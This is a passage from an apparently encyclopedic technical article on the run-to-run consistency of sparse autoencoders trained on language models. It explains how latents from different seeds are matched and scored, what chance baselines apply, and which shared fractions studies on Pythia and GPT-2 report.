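# Run-to-run consistency of sparse autoencoders trained on one fixed model

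## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the question of repeatability

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger neural network as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Researchers use SAEs mainly on large language models, as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They look at the texts that activate a latent, give it a label such as "legal citations" or "adverbs of frequency", and often then treat the latent as something the model itself represents.

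An SAE's list of latents comes from a training run that starts from random numbers. Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which two runs on the same model and data, started from different random numbers, end with the same latents. Two such runs often share only some of their latents. How much this matters depends on what a latent is supposed to be, and therefore on the problem that led people to train SAEs.

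### Activation vectors and what single neurons respond to

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an old, openly available model used in much of this research. Researchers usually take the vector from either the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output, or the output of an MLP, the feed-forward block inside a layer.

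The simplest way to interpret such a network, finding out what each neuron responds to, mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because no single description covers everything they respond to.

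In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in which a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this is Korean", by a direction in the space of activation vectors rather than by a neuron. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The features then interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like slight activity in many others, but this interference is low when most features are absent most of the time.

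Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a smaller example in which one neuron stands for red, another for blue, and purple is the point (1, 1), so two neurons represent three colours. Both neurons respond to purple as well as to their own colour, which makes them polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far findings from toy networks carry over to real ones.

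### How an SAE rewrites the vector

If an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover that set from many such vectors. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to do this for language models.

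Write $x$ for the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $n$ for the number of latents, which is usually many times larger than $d$. The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into $n$ activations, one per latent, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the activations to zero, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$: the better $x$ lines up with it, the more strongly the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The reconstruction is thus a weighted sum,

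$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i,$$

in which all but a few of the weights $z_i$ are zero. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues forced each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to be the same. Many later SAEs only start them off that way and let them drift apart in training, so that a latent has two vectors that one could compare with those of another run.

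Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations that are not sparse, with weight $\lambda$. The loss doesn't measure meaning or whether the larger model uses the direction $d_i$. Researchers hope that training for sparse, accurate reconstruction will also recover the model's features, but this is disputed. It therefore helps to follow *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) in distinguishing a latent, which is a unit of the SAE, from a feature, which is what the latent may or may not represent.

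SAEs differ chiefly in how they enforce sparsity.

- A ReLU SAE, which some papers call standard or vanilla, sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations, to the loss. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain.
- A Gated SAE computes separately which latents fire and how strongly they fire. It too relies on an L1 penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold, which it learns in training, and sets to zero any activation that falls below it.
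- A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs at once. It keeps *k* activations per input on average, and a complicated input can use more of them than a simple one.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points out that each latent's activation can be computed independently with JumpReLU, while with TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how strongly all the others respond to the same input.

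### Width, sparsity, reconstruction and dead latents

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, which ranges from a few thousand to tens of millions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and they cite another group's SAE with 34 million. The sparsity level is the number of latents active on one input. It equals *k* in a TopK SAE and is an average, called L0, in other kinds. The main experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) use a width of 16,384 and a *k* of 64, so one latent in 256 is active on each token.

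Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. A high score is not enough to show that the latents are features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, and it would reveal no structure at all.

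Latents that stop firing during training and never recover are called dead, and the rest are live. The cutoff is a convention that varies between papers. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, whereas Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, count it as alive if it fires at all on 500,000 tokens. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction and by adding an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents on the error the active ones leave behind.

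Dead latents complicate comparisons between runs. A latent that never fires gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so without an auxiliary loss its vectors stay roughly where they were when it stopped firing. If two runs have many dead latents, those latents will differ between the runs for reasons that have little to do with the model under study.

### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that a training run's random number generator starts from. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. In SAE training, the seed can determine the starting weights and which activation vectors the SAE trains on, and in what order.

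The starting weights could affect what a sparse autoencoder learns. At first, every latent points in a random direction. An input mainly adjusts the latents that fire on it, and early in training those are the ones that happened to start out pointing roughly in its direction. In a second run with different starting weights, the same input adjusts latents that started out pointing in other directions. It takes experiments to find out whether the two runs still end up with the same set of directions.

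The main studies isolate the effect of the starting weights by holding the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and gave all nine the same text in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 on GPT-2. They keep a store of 262,144 activation vectors and draw 8,192 of them at random for each training step, but use the same seed for the draws in every run, so only the starting weights differ. Braun and colleagues instead use a seed that sets both the starting weights and the data samples, so either could cause a disagreement between two of their runs.

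Training SAEs from the same seed can also hide the seed's effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect the shared seed helped another group find good matches between latents from neighbouring layers in that collection.

### Why latents have no fixed place in the list

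One might expect to compare two runs by setting latent 1 beside latent 1, latent 2 beside latent 2, and so on. A toy SAE with three latents shows why this fails. Let the activation vector have two entries, let *k* = 1, leave out the offsets, and give each latent the same encoder and decoder vector:

| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
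| Latent 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

When both SAEs receive the vector (3, 4), the three latents in the first produce 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only the largest, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The latents in the second SAE produce 5, 3 and 4, so it keeps latent 1 and also reconstructs (3, 4). The reconstructions match for any other input too, because the second SAE has the same latents in a different order. Yet a comparison by position would find little in common. The cosine similarities at the three positions are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

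In general, one can reorder the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ in any way, reorder the entries of $b_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to match, and leave the function unchanged. With a permutation matrix $P$, which does nothing except reorder,

$$W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}\,\sigma\big(P(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

since $\sigma$ treats all positions alike (a JumpReLU SAE's thresholds have to move along with their latents). Three latents allow six orderings, and *n* latents allow *n*!. Random starting weights give no reason to prefer one over another, so even two runs that had learned identical latents would almost certainly list them differently. Any comparison must first work out which latent in one run corresponds to which in the other.

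A ReLU SAE has a second freedom of this sort, because doubling a latent's encoder vector and offset while halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Standard training recipes remove this freedom by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Cunningham and colleagues had another reason to fix the length, which was to prevent the SAE from lowering its L1 penalty just by lengthening its decoder vectors and shrinking its activations.

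### What repeatability would show

The larger model is fixed before any SAE is trained on it, so the SAE's seed cannot affect whatever features the model has. If the SAE's latents were those features, every successful run should produce the same latents, apart from their order.

Much of the ambition behind SAEs depends on something like repeatability. Elhage and colleagues hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A complete list might make it possible to check claims about everything a model could do, for example that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose observe that such hopes seem to assume that there is a single objective way to divide a network into features, and that an SAE can find it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the goal as a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further.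 They also point out that labelling thousands of latents is expensive, and that much of this work has to be redone if a new run brings new latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also treat reliable discovery of features as a central purpose of SAEs, one that good reconstruction alone does not achieve.

Disagreement between runs would be evidence against the simple picture, but it could have several causes. The model might have more features than the dictionary has room for, so two runs could return different selections of real ones. Both runs might instead capture the same features in different mixtures. Elhage and colleagues remark that *cat* and *car* look like two features, while *cat + car* and *cat − car* look like mixtures of them, although both pairs span the same plane. Or some latents might reflect nothing in the model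 and be left over from the autoencoder's starting weights. Someone who had labelled one of these latents would have found a real feature in the first case, a mixture of features in the second and nothing in the third.

Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence about the model than it looks, because the runs also share the training text and the SAE's design. Braun and colleagues warn that an SAE may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the computations of the network, and two runs on the same text could easily learn the same structure.

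## How latents from two runs are matched and scored

To compare two runs, researchers usually start by taking the cosine between every decoder vector of the first run, $d_i$, and every decoder vector of the second, $d'_j$. Decoder vectors have length one, so the cosine is simply their dot product:

$$C_{ij} = \cos(d_i, d'_j) = d_i^{\top} d'_j.$$

For two SAEs with 16,384 latents each, that makes about 268 million cosines. A table for two runs, A and B, with three latents each is enough to show how the usual measures work:

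| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

### Nearest counterparts

The simplest measure gives each latent its nearest counterpart in the other run, whichever that is. The maximum cosine of latent $i$, and the mean over all $n$ latents, are

$$m_i = \max_j C_{ij}, \qquad \text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i.$$

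Braun and colleagues compared their runs using mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). In the table, the three maxima are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.74, so the MMCS is 0.80. All three maxima are above the usual threshold of 0.7, so all three latents in run A count as shared.

But B2 is the nearest counterpart of both A2 and A3, and B3 is not the nearest counterpart of any latent. The result also depends on which run we start from. If we take the maximum of each column instead of each row, we get 0.95, 0.74 and 0.68. The mean falls only to 0.79, but B3 is below the threshold, so two of the three latents count as shared instead of all three.

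### One-to-one matching

A one-to-one matching removes the double counting by allowing each latent only one partner. Among all the ways of pairing the two lists, one looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the largest total cosine:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

There are too many pairings ($n!$) to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without doing so. In the table it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total of 2.37 and a mean of 0.79. A2 is closer to B2 than to B3, but pairing it with B2 instead of B3 (0.68) would reduce A3's score from 0.74 to 0.30. Two of the three pairs score above 0.7.

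The algorithm maximizes the total cosine similarity and ignores the threshold. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.75 and 0.68 with two candidates, and another has 0.69 and 0.20 with the same two. The algorithm chooses the pairs at 0.68 and 0.69, which total 1.37, so no pair is above 0.7. The other pairing totals 0.95 but includes the pair at 0.75.

Such conflicts are uncommon in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the matched cosine equals the maximum cosine for the vast majority of latents, and that the exceptions are latents whose nearest counterpart was matched to another latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. They use maximum cosine because it takes much less computation, which matters when comparing 96 runs.

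### Adding the encoder

Everything so far uses only the decoder vectors, but two latents might write the same direction and yet respond to different inputs. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors $e_i$ and once on the decoder vectors. They count latent $i$ as shared only if

$$\pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) > 0.7, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) > 0.7.$$

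In their comparison of two SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they chose different ones. Agreement between the matchings therefore suggests a close pair but doesn't guarantee one. Ghosh and colleagues show formally that a one-to-one matching must give every latent a partner, and the same poor partner can be the best one available in both matchings. The matchings could therefore largely agree even when two dictionaries have few close pairs, so the rule also needs the two cosine conditions.

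The encoder conditions can only lower the number of shared latents, so a shared fraction under this rule is stricter than one based on decoder vectors alone. Comparing the two directly would make the SAEs in the stricter study look less repeatable than they are.

### Averages and shared fractions

Song and colleagues prefer a single score for the whole dictionary. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average over the best one-to-one matching, with the sign of each cosine removed:

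$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{i,\pi(i)}|.$$

The formula comes from independent component analysis, an older method for splitting signals into sources. In synthetic tests, where the true directions are known, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one. This version is called GT-MCC.

It is tempting to read a PW-MCC of 0.80 as "80% of the latents agree". But if 75% of the latents have a matched cosine of 0.95 and the other 25% have 0.35, the average is

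$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 0.80,$$

and at a threshold of 0.7 the shared fraction is 75%. If every latent has a matched cosine of 0.80, the average is the same and the shared fraction is 100%. If every latent sits at 0.69, the average is still fairly high but no latent is shared. The PW-MCC of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs on language-model activations does not, therefore, directly contradict the much lower shared fractions in Paulo and Belrose. To know whether the results disagree, one would need the distribution of the cosines behind both.

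Taking the absolute value of the cosine also affects the score. In independent component analysis, the sign of a component is arbitrary because flipping the component and its coefficient together leaves the signal unchanged. An SAE's activations are normally zero or positive, so a latent can add its decoder vector but not subtract it. Two latents with a cosine of −0.9 push the reconstruction in nearly opposite directions, yet they contribute 0.9 to PW-MCC, while the 0.7 rule does not count them as a match. Different features did sometimes lie at opposite ends of one line in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. PW-MCC is always at least as high as the signed version, and the difference depends on how many near-opposite pairs the two dictionaries contain.

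### Reappearance over many runs

A comparison of two runs gives a yes or no for each latent. With more runs, one can ask how reliably it comes back. Gerasimov and colleagues take one run as the anchor and estimate the reappearance probability of each of its latents as the fraction of the $N$ other runs that contain a close enough counterpart:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}, \qquad \theta = 0.7.$$

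The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. With 96 runs, $N$ is 95. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a counterpart in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a counterpart in at most four. If the runs are independent, the number of runs with a counterpart follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is about 0.05 when the true probability is one half.

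The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the average shared fraction between the anchor and another run, about 0.75 in the main set-up. The individual values distinguish a dictionary in which three quarters of the latents always return from one in which every latent returns in three quarters of runs, since the mean is the same for both.

Most studies don't have the compute for 96 runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, train three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70m and call a latent stable if it has a counterpart in both of the other two. This test is much looser than one based on 96 runs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass it 49% of the time, although it would fall well short of Gerasimov and colleagues' cutoff. In a check that Lim and colleagues ran with five seeds, the same latent would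 need a counterpart in all four other runs and would pass 24% of the time.

Pairwise scores are also dependent when they share an SAE. Nine SAEs give 36 pairs, and each SAE is in eight of them, so one odd run affects eight scores. A standard error that treats the 36 scores as independent is too small. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats pairwise scores as dependent.

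### What unrelated dictionaries would score

Even two dictionaries of random directions have a mean maximum cosine above zero, because each latent gets to choose the best of thousands of candidates. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$ its distribution is close to a normal one, and the largest of $F$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean. The chance level is therefore roughly

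$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.16, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. A threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions in that space, so chance will practically never produce a match.

The chance baseline depends mainly on the number of dimensions, because $F$ enters only through its logarithm. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the baseline from the exact statistics of such maxima and gets within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu reports a mean maximum cosine of 0.73 for SAEs on a small modular-arithmetic transformer with $d = 128$. This is 2.44 times chance, so chance is about 0.30, twice the level for GPT-2.

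A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible multiple of chance depends on the chance level. With chance at 0.30, even identical dictionaries would reach only 3.3 times chance. Liu's figure for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, is 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but the maximum there is also much higher, so the larger multiple doesn't by itself mean closer agreement. A score's position between chance and 1 is easier to compare. For example, with chance at 0.30, a score of 0.73 is 61% of the way from chance to 1.

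Chance inflates scores most in small synthetic problems. Song and colleagues test their metric on data with 16 true directions in eight dimensions. The formula above gives a chance level of 0.83 for this case, which is too high because the normal approximation is inaccurate in so few dimensions. A direct calculation gives about 0.68 for the best absolute cosine between one random direction and 16 others. One-to-one matching lowers the average further, to a rough estimate of 0.6. In this test, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, far above chance. A standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63, which may not indicate even partial recovery, since random directions might score nearly as well.

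Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model can reconstruct activations well even when their agreement across runs is near chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes runs on a limited store of activations where reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder vector similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. It therefore recommends reporting every agreement score next to the baseline for that metric.

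Random directions are a lenient baseline, because real dictionaries aren't spread evenly over the space, and dense clusters might make two dictionaries easier to match. Lim and colleagues checked this by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, which keeps all the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair passed 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has the same architecture as the real model but has learned nothing. Over a wide range of thresholds, the stable fraction collapsed and unstable latents dominated. The training recipe therefore doesn't produce high agreement on arbitrary activations.

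### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

Two latents can have a cosine similarity well above chance without being copies of the same latent. At a cosine of 0.7, for example, their decoder vectors are about 46 degrees apart. Only 49% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 can match a latent for a single concept with a latent for a mixture of concepts. For example, run A might learn the perpendicular unit directions *cat* and *car*, while run B learns *cat + car* and *cat − car*, scaled to length one. The cosine of *cat* with *cat − car* is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, and so is that of *car* with *cat + car*. Both latents therefore count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but neither does at 0.75.

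For a pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones. When the groups are well separated, few pairs are borderline, so moving the threshold slightly reclassifies few pairs. The shared fraction still depends on the threshold, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold for several kinds of SAE, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose in all of them, but the ranking of the SAE types stayed the same. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages.

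Thresholds can also be too strict. Lim and colleagues found very few matches in one setting, $k = 256$. To test whether the threshold of 0.7 was the cause, they computed for each $k$ how similar a latent is to the most similar of several random others, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. The proportion of latents with a match at $k = 256$ rose from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 65.7–83.5% that the same procedure gave for smaller $k$.

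Dead latents had a similar effect in the same setting, where 69.3% of the latents never fired. Only 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of those that fired often enough to evaluate. Dead latents also lower an average score. If a tenth of the latents are dead and match at a chance level of 0.15 while the rest average 0.85, the whole dictionary averages 0.78.

Attempts to revive dead latents can instead raise the score. In Liu's experiments, resampling, which restarts dead latents during training, raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of runs without resampling. Liu calls this a phantom consistency, produced by the training procedure rather than by learned structure. Anyone who measured agreement at epoch 10 would have concluded that the two dictionaries were nearly the same.

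### Whether matched latents fire together

Cosine similarity compares the weights of two latents, but people interpret a latent mostly by looking at the inputs that activate it. If two matched latents are versions of the same feature, they should activate on the same tokens.

Lim and colleagues tested this by recording each stable latent's activations on held-out text and correlating them with those of its best match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90 at both $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. It was no higher than 0.03 when they replaced the best match with the second-best match in the other run, the latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, or a random latent that fires about equally often. This gap makes it unlikely that the best match is just one of many similar directions.

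At $k = 64$, the median correlation was higher for the most crowded tenth of the latents (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87), even though one would most expect such a mix-up in crowded regions of the dictionary, where the runner-up is closest. This is good evidence that decoder matching finds real counterparts, at least for latents that have one in every other run. Lim and colleagues did not label latents that match in only some runs, so it is unclear whether the same holds for them.

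Descriptions of latents give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Paulo and Belrose show a pair with cosine similarity 0.75 in which an automatic labelling system described both latents as percentage signs. In a pair at 0.44, it described the latent from one run as legal-citation abbreviations and the latent from the other as punctuation. But they chose the pairs above 0.7 because both descriptions were good, and the pairs below 0.7 because one was good and the other bad, so the examples illustrate a difference between the two groups but don't measure it.

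### Whether removing matched latents has the same effect

Lim and colleagues point out that latents that fire together might still have different effects in the model. Testing this requires intervening on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that evaluates matching methods by ablation (removing a latent's contribution) and by substitution tests.

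Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran an ablation test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li subtracts a latent's contribution at one layer, lets the later layers run, and records the change in the output, $\delta$. Doing the same with the matched latent from another run gives a second change, $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 held-out images, is

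$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Li trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder vectors to match each sampled latent to one latent in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

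| Encoder and layer | SAE width | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Every pair that passed the test had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. But among pairs that cleared both thresholds, 41% failed in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. Two latents can therefore satisfy a rule close to Paulo and Belrose's strict one and still have noticeably different effects. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, so the passes were not due to chance.

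The share that passes depends on the tolerance, which Li chose. Lowering the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the share to 7.5% in the first setting and 61% in the third, while raising it to 0.5 increases the share to 16% and 75%. The SAEs also differ from those in most language-model studies. Li trained each set on only 4,000 images, and in the first setting an average of 552 latents were active at once. The percentages may not carry over to language models, but the reason 0.7 is too loose for this purpose applies generally.

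To see it, compare what the two latents add at the layer itself, before any later layer runs. On each token, a latent adds its decoder vector multiplied by its activation. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations over all tokens, and $r$ the length of the second list divided by that of the first. Expanding the square gives an error at the layer of

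$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Small disagreements in direction and in firing compound because the error depends on the product of the two cosines. With equally strong activations ($r = 1$) and both cosines at 0.7, the error is $2 - 2 \times 0.49 = 1.02$. Removing nothing would give an error of 1, so using the matched latent is no better than doing nothing. With both cosines at 0.9, the error is 0.38, which still fails. With both at 0.95, it is 0.195, which passes.

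Li also used a separate set of SAEs to fit a rule that predicts the result from the weights alone. The best thresholds were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine, and the rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each setting. Predictions from the layer error, which also uses the activations, were wrong for at most 1.3%. The decoder cosine alone would not have been enough. In one check, Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder vectors to other latents, leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every matched decoder cosine was then exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

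Close agreement at the layer doesn't guarantee the same effect on the output, because the later layers are nonlinear and can enlarge a small difference. In Li's third setting, one pair had a layer error of 0.178, well within the limit, but an output error of 0.451. The result was the same on images Li had not used to select the pair.

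## How much two runs share, and how model, width and training change it

Most later studies of run-to-run consistency start from a comparison that Paulo and Belrose first posted in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data. Two runs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. On an MLP of Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

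These percentages are too imprecise for small differences between studies to mean much. In a blog post on the same subject, EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, reports a shared fraction of 53% for two SAEs on Pythia-160M. That differs from the paper's figure by 11 points, although the MLP, width, amount of text and matching rule all appear to be the same.

### Latents found in only one of nine runs

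A latent that two runs don't share might still appear in most other runs, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs. For every possible group of two to nine SAEs, they counted how many of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any other SAE in the group. The average fell slowly as the groups grew. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

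That is far more than one would expect if all latents were equally likely to return. If each latent had a 42% chance of finding a counterpart in any other run, independently of the rest, the fraction with no counterpart in eight runs would be

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3%. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. In the extreme case, 35% of them never return, and the other 65% return in about 65% of runs, which again gives an average of 42%.

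Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the decline. Writing $u(m)$ for the fraction of latents found in only one of $m$ runs, they compared a plain power law with one that levels off above zero:

$$u(m) \approx a\,m^{-b} + c.$$

The version with the constant $c$ fitted significantly better. Taken literally, this means some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many runs one added. Nine runs are too few to establish that, because they barely distinguish latents that never return from latents that rarely do. A latent that returns in 1% of runs has a 92% chance of being absent from all eight other runs.

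A single run finds only some of the latents the training procedure can find. If 35% of the latents in each of nine dictionaries appear in none of the others, the nine together contain about 103,000 such latents, more than three times the width of one SAE.

### Higher agreement on GPT-2

In earlier work on GPT-2, the seed seemed to matter much less. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and Braun and colleagues both found that two runs share more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU, and that these differences could explain the higher overlap.

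The number of latents is a weak explanation for Braun and colleagues' result. Their SAEs started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia-160M SAEs. About 26,000 were alive in the ReLU SAE they examined most closely, so that dictionary was smaller only if dead latents are excluded. The type of SAE probably matters more, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Braun and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, the mean maximum cosine similarity of the decoder vectors.

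Braun and colleagues also trained end-to-end SAEs of the same initial width, with the goal of keeping the language model's output unchanged rather than reconstructing the activation vector. Two of these SAEs started from different seeds learned quite different latents. When the loss also required accurate activations at later layers, the runs again learned similar latents. Repeatability therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the model, and in this case it was lower with the looser objective.

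The largest study, from June 2026, also uses GPT-2, but with TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 with 1 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE has 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. On average, a latent has a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs.

The reappearance probabilities have two peaks. Many latents return in nearly every run, a smaller group returns in almost none, and the rest are spread out in between. In a comparison of SAE types, Gerasimov and colleagues report that 52% of the latents in this set-up are stable and 10% are unstable, which leaves 38% between the two cutoffs. In a comparison of models, they report 45% and 8% for the same layer, width and type of SAE, which leaves 47%. For the overall average to be 75%, the latents in the middle must return in roughly 60–70% of runs. A single SAE from this set-up would therefore contain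 many latents that appear in most other runs but are missing from a good many.

### Why 30%, 42% and 75% are compatible

The three headline figures come from experiments that differ in almost every respect:

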